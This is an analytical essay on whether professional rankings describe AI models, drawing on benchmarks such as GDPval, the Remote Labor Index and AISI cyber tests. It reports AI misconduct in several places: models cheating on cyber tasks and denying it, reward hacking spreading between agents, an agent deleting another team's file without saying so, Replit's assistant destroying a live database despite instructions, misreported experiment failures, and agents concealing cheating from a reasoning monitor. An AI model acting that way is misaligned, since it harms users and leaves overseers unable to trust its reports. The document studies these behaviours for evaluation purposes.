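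A model that "can complete expert-level tasks" may still succeed at them very rarely. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each of eight expert-level tasks on any attempt and gets ten attempts at each, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. An employer would not call a person an expert for one success in 80 attempts. The first expert-level completions in 2025 therefore showed only that such tasks were within reach, and the 73% in April 2026 is a much stronger result.

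Even a high success rate on separate tasks may not carry over to a whole operation. AISI points out that its expert-level tasks test specific skills in isolation, while real attacks link dozens of steps. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, it finishes with probability *p*³², which is about 52% when *p* is 0.98 but only 3% when *p* is 0.90. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the calculation exaggerates the drop. It still shows how a model can look expert on single tasks yet fail nearly every long one, and how a modest gain in reliability can let it succeed regularly.

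When a model gets stuck partway through a range, evaluators can't easily tell whether it doesn't know enough about security to get past that step or has lost track of a long plan. A human apprentice could tell them which it was. AISI acknowledges that the number of steps completed does not distinguish between the two explanations.

A model can also complete a task without using the skill that the label refers to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. If a model finds the answer through a flaw in the test, its success is not evidence of the ten years' worth of skill. Evaluators have to read records of how the model reached its solution before they count it.

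A model's level also depends on how much computing evaluators allow, which the AI Security Institute measures in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that larger token budgets reveal higher success rates. The institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in some comparisons and 50 million in its April tests of expert-level tasks. Two evaluators using different budgets could put the same model at different levels, so a label should include the token budget. Time limits also affect people, but human ranks usually assume the ordinary working conditions of a profession.

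### Hours instead of years

AISI also rates its tasks by how long a human expert would take. It then estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. For example, it estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's set.

Hours are a better unit than years in one respect, because a researcher can time an expert at work but cannot observe that a task requires a decade of experience. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The hours measure also comes with a stated reliability, which the label "expert-level" lacks.

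It shares the main weakness of the four levels, though. Time measures how hard a task is for people, and a ten-minute task may be harder for a model than a ten-hour one. The scale also has an upper limit, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell at what length the model would begin to fail.

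### Percentiles of which people?

Percentile schemes rate a system by the share of people it outperforms instead of by job titles and years of experience. The best known is Levels of AGI, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most cognitive work. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

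These definitions are clearer than "PhD-level", but they depend on who counts as a skilled adult. Martínez estimates that GPT-4's bar exam score was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed. GPT-4 would therefore be "competent" if the skilled adults are first-time candidates, but not if they are only the people who passed.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons with "human level" often mislead when the baseline comes from a narrow population. They propose calibrating test questions against the world population on a logarithmic scale. If each level meant a tenfold drop in the share of people who succeed, one person in ten could answer a level 1 question and one in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. The scale would end near level 10 because there are about eight billion people.

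A fixed population removes the ambiguity about who counts as a skilled adult and makes results on different tests comparable. But a question that few people can answer isn't necessarily difficult. A simple question about Polish procurement rules would get a high level because few people read Polish and fewer have any reason to learn the rules, even though a Polish clerk might find it easy. The levels also have to be partly estimated, because nobody can test a representative sample of humanity on every question.

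An overall rating also requires a rule for combining tasks. Suppose a model reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on six of a job's ten tasks and the 30th on the other four. Levels of AGI bases a general rating on performance across most tasks, so on these ten tasks the model would count as a virtuoso. If the rating were based on its average percentile, about 71, the model would be competent. If it were based on the weakest task, the model would fall below competent. The choice of rule matters less for people, because someone at the 99th percentile on six parts of a job is seldom at the 30th on the rest.

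Researchers can avoid choosing a rule by reporting the profile itself. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues use 18 rubrics to describe what a task demands and how strong a system is on each kind of demand, and they predict from these descriptions how the system will do on new tasks. A hospital or law firm could then check a model's profile against the demands of the intended work without first giving the model a human rank.

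## Blind comparison with professionals' finished work

An employer can also compare finished work instead of ranks and profiles. It gives a professional and a model the same assignment with the same files, removes the names from their work, and asks others in the profession which version is better. Recruiters call such an assignment a work sample.

Like a typing test, this comparison measures the work directly, so the model doesn't need to share any trait with the professional. If a lawyer who doesn't know which is which judges a model's summary of a lease to be as good as a colleague's, the client has a good summary. However, the result covers only assignments like the ones in the sample.

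Blind comparison does require that judges can read human and AI work the same way. Professionals form their reading habits on human work, where tidy formatting usually goes with careful checking. The Polish examiners thought the judgment GPT-4.1 wrote looked professional until they read it closely, which a hurried judge might not have done. A blind comparison is therefore reliable only if judges spend enough time on each document.

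### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), published by OpenAI in September 2025, is the best-known comparison of this kind. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations whose members earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. They were chosen by taking about five such occupations with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American gross domestic product (GDP). An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for factors such as importance and frequency, so up to 40% of the work in some of these jobs was outside the test.

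The team then recruited people from these occupations to write assignments based on work they had done. Recruits needed at least four years of experience (the average was 14) and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each assignment consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished version, which took about seven hours on average. At least three reviewers checked each of the 1,320 assignments. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, and based its published results on these.

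Judges from the same occupation compared unlabelled versions and spent more than an hour on each comparison. Every model attempted every assignment three times, and three judges graded each attempt. Judges rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as the professional's or better, the highest share among the seven models. Among OpenAI's own models, judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 39.0%. All of these models are more than a year old, and the leading models of late 2026 would very probably score higher.

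Parity on this scale is slightly above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If judges call a share *t* of comparisons a tie, a competitor exactly as good as the professional would score

(1 + *t*)/2,

which is 55% if one comparison in ten is a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 was thus somewhat behind professionals with 14 years of experience. Nobody with one year of experience did the same assignments, so the test has no known-groups check, and a junior might have come just as close.

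Two judges of the same pair agreed 71% of the time. To see what that does to the scores, ignore ties and suppose that each judge picks the truly better version with probability *q*. Two judges then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. If the model's version is truly better on a share *w* of assignments, judges will prefer it in a share

*qw* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*)

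of comparisons. A model with a true share of 33% would score 39%, the same as GPT-5. Imperfect judging pulls scores towards 50% and so flatters a model that is behind. The calculation is crude, since it doesn't allow any score below 18% and GPT-4o got 12.5%. Judges evidently agree more often when the gap is wide, and some of their disagreement is probably about taste.

The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Brodeur and colleagues asked the scorers in their emergency-department study to guess who had written each list. Asking GDPval's judges the same question would show how much these habits revealed about who had written the work.

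### Is a 39% win rate useful?

An employer doesn't need a model to reach parity before it saves time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who lets the model try an assignment once, reviews the result and does the job alone if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review, *H* the time the professional would need alone and *w* the model's win rate. On the 220 assignments *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109, while GPT-5 needed only four or five minutes. With a win rate of 39% the total comes to about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o's 12.5% it comes to about 464 minutes, so the professional would have been faster without the model.

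The break-even win rate is (*M* + *R*)/*H*, or about 28% here. It depends mostly on how long checking takes, which is why a model that writes 90 times faster than a person saved so little. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every bad deliverable and that a missed mistake has no further consequences. Judges rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, so the second assumption is risky in medicine or law.

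### What the assignments leave out

GDPval's requests contain everything the model needs, including where to find figures in the reference files and how to format the result. At work, someone has to find that out, often by asking a client or manager. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this difference by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out such guidance. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

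The benchmark also excludes assignments that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Each model produces one version and gets no feedback. A new accountant's first draft is often poor too, and a manager cares at least as much about the second draft, which GDPval doesn't test.

### Projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a second test, which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built from freelance work. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The test has 240 projects in 23 categories, such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Most were jobs a client had already paid for, at a median price of $200.

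Three judges compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, mostly cheap ones, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Agents' failures included an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, and drawings of houses whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

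The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but this is weak evidence that they were consistent. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. Two of the researchers provided better evidence by regrading 50 random projects, in which they found no deliverable that the judges had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, the rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, so the best agent's true success rate could have been about 8%, still far below the results on GDPval.

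Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the same update, gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, based on the 218 projects it attempted before American export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

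Part of this rise comes from larger budgets and a different set-up. In the original test an agent's attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. By July the limit was $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the others, and agents had up to 24 hours. A second agent, playing a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for correction until it approved them or the money ran out. The $150 limit is close to the $200 that the median freelancer earned, so an agent that succeeded at that price would not always be much cheaper than a freelancer.

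### Why the two levels were so far apart

In autumn 2025, AI nearly matched professionals on one test and failed 97% of professional projects on another. The table shows how the tests differed.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Assignments written by salaried professionals from past work | Past projects, mostly by freelancers |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
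| Common products | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | Video, 3D models, floor plans, audio, games |
| Judges know which version is the AI's | No, as far as possible | Yes |
| Success | Judge rates the AI's version at least as good | As good as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best result, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, and they also left out business writing and advertising copy. If writing had made up a tenth of the projects and the best agent had passed 80% of the writing projects, the same agent's overall rate would have been 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 10%, instead of 2.5%. GDPval contains much more research and writing. The two tests agree fairly well where they overlap, since the freelance projects that agents did complete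 included reports, logos and interactive charts.

The two benchmarks also have different pass standards. GDPval's judges choose the better of two versions, so a flawed AI document wins if the professional's is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, the human version is acceptable by design, and one critical flaw fails the AI's. Its judges also know which version the AI made, which may count against it. This had little effect when most AI deliverables had glaring faults, but it could matter now that about four in ten pass.

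File formats explain much of the rest. Corrupted or unusable files affected 17.6% of AI deliverables on the Remote Labor Index, while GDPval's judges mentioned unusable files in about 1% of cases. An agent that can't watch the video it made, or view the building it drew from different angles, doesn't notice what is wrong with it. Checking mattered even for office documents. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files in GDPval contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to check its work. The share of runs in which it inspected its own output then rose from 15% to 97%, the squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points. The second agent in the July version of the freelance test also checked the work.

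This suggests that some of the early gap came from tools and habits that developers could fix quickly, which fits the rise to 41.3%. Assignment length seems to matter less than one might expect. GDPval win rates fell steadily as assignments got longer, but 新智元 reports that on the freelance projects, the time a person needed poorly predicted what AI could do.

AI judges would be cheaper and make both tests easier to repeat, but they are not yet good enough. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human judges 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which human judges agreed with each other. On the freelance projects, though, AI judges tuned on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly 3 and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

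### Other employers, other standards

In July 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported that popular language models scored below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026). How far that is from human level depends on what professionals would score on the same tasks, marked the same way. On a test like GDPval, a competitor as good as the professionals gets a little over 50%, whereas on a checklist of everything an employee must get right, a good employee gets close to 100%. A score of 25% is therefore about half the human level on the first kind of test and about a quarter on the second.

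Epoch AI uses a checklist of this sort for its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave six models these tasks, which require them to gather their own context. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the checklist items, but every one of their deliverables would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newer models didn't meet the employee standard either.

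Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, but they test what GDPval leaves out, and the models did worse on the open-ended ones. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try and Epoch now partly automates it. As with the freelance projects, which left out writing, the score covers only the remaining work, so it understates how much of the whole job a model can do.

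Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) would instead choose tasks by their value to AI's customers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they call it a mistake to select occupations by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for tracking the strongest models, but it is a poor basis for saying that AI works at the level of "professionals", most of whom do other things.

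### A model takes a hiring test

Employers also use work samples when they recruit. Anthropic gives applicants for performance engineering, the job of making software run faster on particular hardware, a difficult take-home test with a two-hour limit. In November 2025 the company announced that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any human applicant ever had. The comparison group is unusually good, because the applicants wanted the job and presumably include the engineers Anthropic went on to hire.

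Anthropic added that the test measures technical ability and judgement under time pressure, but not collaboration, communication or the instincts people develop over years. A company can leave these out of a two-hour test because it also interviews applicants and reads about their previous jobs. As with expert-level hacking tasks, a model's success doesn't imply the other abilities that a person with the same result would usually have. Although the claim about the model's score is as strong as such claims get, the claim that it can do the job still needs evidence from longer work with colleagues.

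### Which claims a work sample supports

In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide how far a result generalises. They ask evaluators to name the activity that the task represents, describe the setting, and score the product that the next person in the process would receive. An occupational label such as "healthcare" is too broad to name the activity because it covers many kinds of work, while a component such as "summarisation" is too narrow. Hua and colleagues propose 18 activities of intermediate breadth, including inspection, advising and record-keeping, derived from the American government's database of occupational tasks.

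Hua and colleagues discuss a GDPval assignment in which the model, acting as a federal grants manager, builds a tool for assessing applicants' risk. A good result is evidence that the model can produce a specified compliance document from full instructions. It doesn't show that the model can administer grants, because nobody in the test uses the tool to review an application, approves the result or audits it later. Hua and colleagues would also have judges check whether the product used the right sources, stayed within the role's authority and left the next person enough information to continue. Judges asked only which version is better might overlook all of these.

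The number of assignments limits the claim as well. If a model succeeds on about half of *n* independent assignments, its measured success rate has a standard error of

√(0.25/*n*).

The standard error is about 3 percentage points across GDPval's 220 published assignments, which is precise enough for a claim about digital office work in general. For the five assignments in a single occupation, it is about 22 points. Grading several attempts at each assignment reduces the error a little, but a claim that a model matches accountants would still rest on five accounting assignments.

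An accounting firm can do better for its own purposes by using Reynolds's replacement method to test the model on a sample of its past jobs. It needs about 100 jobs to estimate, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, how often its partners would accept the model's work.

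## Errors in use: equal scores, different mistakes

A firm that tests a model on 100 of its past jobs learns how often the work is acceptable, but less about the jobs that went wrong. Two workers who each fail on five jobs in 100 can cause very different amounts of trouble. One might leave typing errors in five letters, while the other sends five clients somebody else's file. They have the same failure rate but different error profiles. An error profile covers which mistakes a person or system makes, how serious and visible they are, and how often they recur.

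An employer can infer something from a person's rank about both their average performance and the mistakes they are likely to make. A law partner who has supervised many second-year associates knows roughly what they get wrong and checks for it. If someone tells the partner that a model works "at the level of a second-year associate" because its average score is the same, the partner may check for the wrong things.

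### How serious the mistakes are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a measure of severity from safety engineering. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. In one set, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent and can issue refunds and change bookings. Another language model read the records, looked for broken rules, such as a wrong charge or a skipped identity check, and rated each one as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1) in severity. The risk is

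*P*(violation) × average severity of a violation.

If two agents each break a rule on 4% of requests, but one commits only low-severity violations and the other only high-severity ones, their risk scores are 0.01 and 0.04. In the tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Most violations were low or medium in severity, and the newest models committed far fewer violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep this risk measure out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

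The scale is probably too narrow, since it treats a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low one. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant made by the software company Replit, which deleted a customer's live database despite instructions forbidding it. That is far more than four times as bad as a mistake in a booking. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on LessWrong, collects more than 3,000 real cases of AI systems gaming their tasks. The harm ranges from minor inconvenience to losses of thousands of dollars, though a collection like this can't show how often such cases happen.

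An average can also hide mistakes concentrated in one part of a job. PrIME-LLM, the clinical score on which GPT-5 reached 78%, penalises uneven performance for this reason. The geometric mean is a simpler way to get the same effect. Suppose one model scores 80% at each of four stages of a case, while another scores 100% at three stages and 20% at the fourth. Both average 80%, but the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, is 80% for the first model and 67% for the second. The penalty makes sense if the model will handle whole cases, because every patient passes through the weak stage. A hospital that wants help with only one stage should look at the score for that stage.

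### Whether a reviewer would notice

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had about 30 years of experience. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied yes. The other side's lawyers exposed the mistake when they could not find the decisions. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI, which held more than 400 cases by October 2025. This count doesn't give an error rate, because it includes only inventions that a court noticed and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

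An invented decision is very hard to catch unless the reviewer looks it up, because it has plausible party names, a court and a page number. Human lawyers more often cite a real decision for something it doesn't say, or miss a later ruling that overturned it. A partner who reviews an associate's work therefore concentrates on whether the argument holds and assumes that the cases exist. That habit suits an associate's work but not that of a model with the same number of mistakes. It is easy to change, since a clerk or a simple program can look up every citation.

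Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking what it did. Constantin reports that most of the five leading models that cheated on the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks did not admit it when asked.

### Guessing instead of declining

A professional who doesn't know something can say so. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models give a wrong answer instead. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

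wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

The rate therefore covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and never give partial answers. An exam that counts only correct answers would give both models 70%. Of the remaining 300 questions, the first model answers 59% incorrectly and declines the rest, giving 177 wrong answers and declining 123 questions. The second answers only 4% incorrectly, giving 12 wrong answers and declining 288 questions. A user who gets an answer from the first model has about a 20% chance of getting a wrong one, compared with under 2% for the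 second.

A low rate alone is not a reason to trust a model. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. A high rate matters less in a model that knows a lot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on the test, with 79% correct, and had the highest net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. It therefore got about 12% of all questions wrong, which is somewhat more than half of those it didn't answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy. Both models guess often, and a user who can't check the answers may be better served by a less accurate model that declines more often.

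Test design is part of the cause. A test that gives credit for correct answers and deducts nothing for wrong ones rewards models, and the companies that train them, for attempting every question, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it launched the benchmark. The multiple-choice part of the American bar exam gives human candidates the same incentive, but a lawyer who guesses on the exam usually knows not to guess when advising a client. Models have also been overconfident on tests of clinical judgement, including script concordance tests.

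Developers' own figures can give a very different impression. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it changed the hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2% to 2% (Fortune, 2026). That rate comes from a different test than the 59% for the later model, so the two don't conflict, but readers need to know what each percentage is a share of.

### The same task five times

Employers usually assume that someone who did a task well on Monday can do it on Tuesday. To check this for AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a given task, its consistency is the average over all tasks of

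(2*p* − 1)².

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can each succeed in 80% of runs but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, its consistency is 0.36. A manager can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but not the second, because it is equally likely to fail on every task. If its runs are independent, the second agent has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding five times in a row on a given task.

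Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the developer allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find several ways to solve the same problem. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. Models handled technical faults such as failed connections well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, which would rarely trouble a person.

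Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, so a reviewer could not use their confidence to decide which results to check.

These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up. The customer service benchmark shrank from 50 tasks to 26 after other researchers found errors in 24 of them. The strongest models of late 2026 came out too late to be included. They may be more consistent, but the earlier trend gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

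Inconsistency has one advantage. If the second agent chooses between two options, a user can run it five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 94% of the time. The first agent would repeat its mistakes and stay at 80%. This works only if someone can compare the answers before any of them takes effect, so it doesn't help with an agent that issues refunds.

### When advisers fail together

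Majority votes work because different advisers make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 5% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do, and the probability is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7%. Three copies of a model that always give the same answer are wrong together 5% of the time, so the second and third copies add nothing. The error rate of each adviser is the same in both cases.

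Real systems fall in between. In a simple model of this, the three advisers share a single answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer independently. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.05*r* + 0.007(1 − *r*),

which is about 1.6% if *r* is 0.2 and 2.9% if *r* is 0.5. Even a modest tendency to fail together removes much of the benefit of a second and third opinion.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate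 models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The errors of the best models, which a hospital would most want for a second opinion, are therefore among the least independent.

Human colleagues share textbooks and teachers, so their errors are not independent either. But one doctor's mistaken belief affects that doctor's patients, while a mistake in a popular model can affect every clinic that uses it, just as the trick that beats KataGo works against every copy of the program.

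### How cheating spreads between agents

Copies of a model can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to fool the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

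When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

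Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents may also copy cheats because they see in the record a method that works, which fits the fact that they copied rejected cheats too. Both probably play a part. Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning, and to two after a second warning.

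The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, so the rates are weak evidence about work in which honest effort succeeds. Even so, the same model with the same instructions cheated in 7% of cases when alone and in most cases when it had a cheating teammate. Testing one agent alone may therefore reveal little about how a team of them will behave.

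### Conduct and cheating rates

A licence certifies conduct as well as competence. An exam score doesn't certify a model's conduct, but some evaluators have begun to measure it directly.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often agents cheat when given ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines figures from both sources.

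| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could differ only slightly from Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

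Models with similar capability scores can behave differently. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 on Artificial Analysis's general capability index, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59. If both earned the same professional rank on that basis, an employer could not tell from the rank that Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of Gray Swan's runs, at least about twice as often as Opus 5.5.

An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks has about a 15% chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks, and one that cheats on 4.1% has about a 57% chance. Everyday work probably offers fewer tempting shortcuts than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the rates in practice are likely to be lower. An employer who learned that a junior engineer had deleted a colleague's files to meet a target, and had not mentioned it, would hesitate to leave that engineer unsupervised, however good the code was. For models at the bottom of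 the table, "engineer-level" can describe at most their technical skill.

A model that behaves well on one measure may behave badly on another. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate but one of the higher guessing rates. Models can also rank differently on different tests of the same behaviour. According to Vaid, another team found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, but in Vaid's own experiments the only Claude model never cheated and every OpenAI model did. A cheating rate therefore needs a description of the test behind it, just as a percentile needs a description of the comparison group.

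Training against cheating can make it harder to detect. Vaid describes earlier research in which agents lost reward if a monitor detected cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. A low measured rate of cheating is more convincing if evaluators checked the agent's changes to files as well as its written reasoning.

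### Human professionals have the same faults

A defender of human ranks can reply that professionals have these faults too. They make mistakes, including the physicists whose solutions GPT-6 Astra corrected, and they are overconfident. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (Meyer, Payne and colleagues, 2013), 118 doctors diagnosed two easy and two difficult cases. Their accuracy fell from 55% on the easy cases to 6% on the difficult ones, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

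People are inconsistent too. When pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsy results twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61 (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, *Noise*, *Harvard Business Review*, 2016). People also copy one another's misconduct. In 2022 the American securities regulator fined Ernst & Young $100 million, partly because auditors had shared answers to the ethics exam that accountants take for their licence. Vaid's theory of why agents copy cheats draws on decades of research showing that people break a rule more readily when they see others break it.

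The reply defeats the simple argument that guessing or inconsistency disqualifies a model from a professional rank. If a model cites a wrong authority in 2% of memos and associates do so in 4%, the model is better on that point, and we shouldn't prefer the associates just because the model's errors look stranger.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the label, because a rank lets people predict what kinds of mistakes to expect, as well as how many. Over a long time, professions have built protections suited to people who tire, know roughly which subjects they are weak in, and fear being caught. These include second readers for biopsies, appeals, insurance and the threat of losing a licence. Copies of a model don't tire, but they can all fail on the same case, and a regulator can't discipline them, although it can discipline the person who relied on them.

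### When the difference does no harm

An unfamiliar pattern of errors matters much less if someone checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues say that AI coding assistants are widely used despite being unreliable because programmers review the code. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

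As in Reynolds's example of legal memos, the relevant measure is how many mistakes remain after checking. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 10% of memos, always an invented citation, and a lookup program catches 98% of them. Then 0.2% of memos reach the client with a serious mistake. If an associate makes serious mistakes in only 4% of memos, but they are subtler and the partner misses a quarter of them, 1% of the associate's memos reach the client with a serious mistake. The model's finished memos are therefore safer, even though it makes serious mistakes more often.

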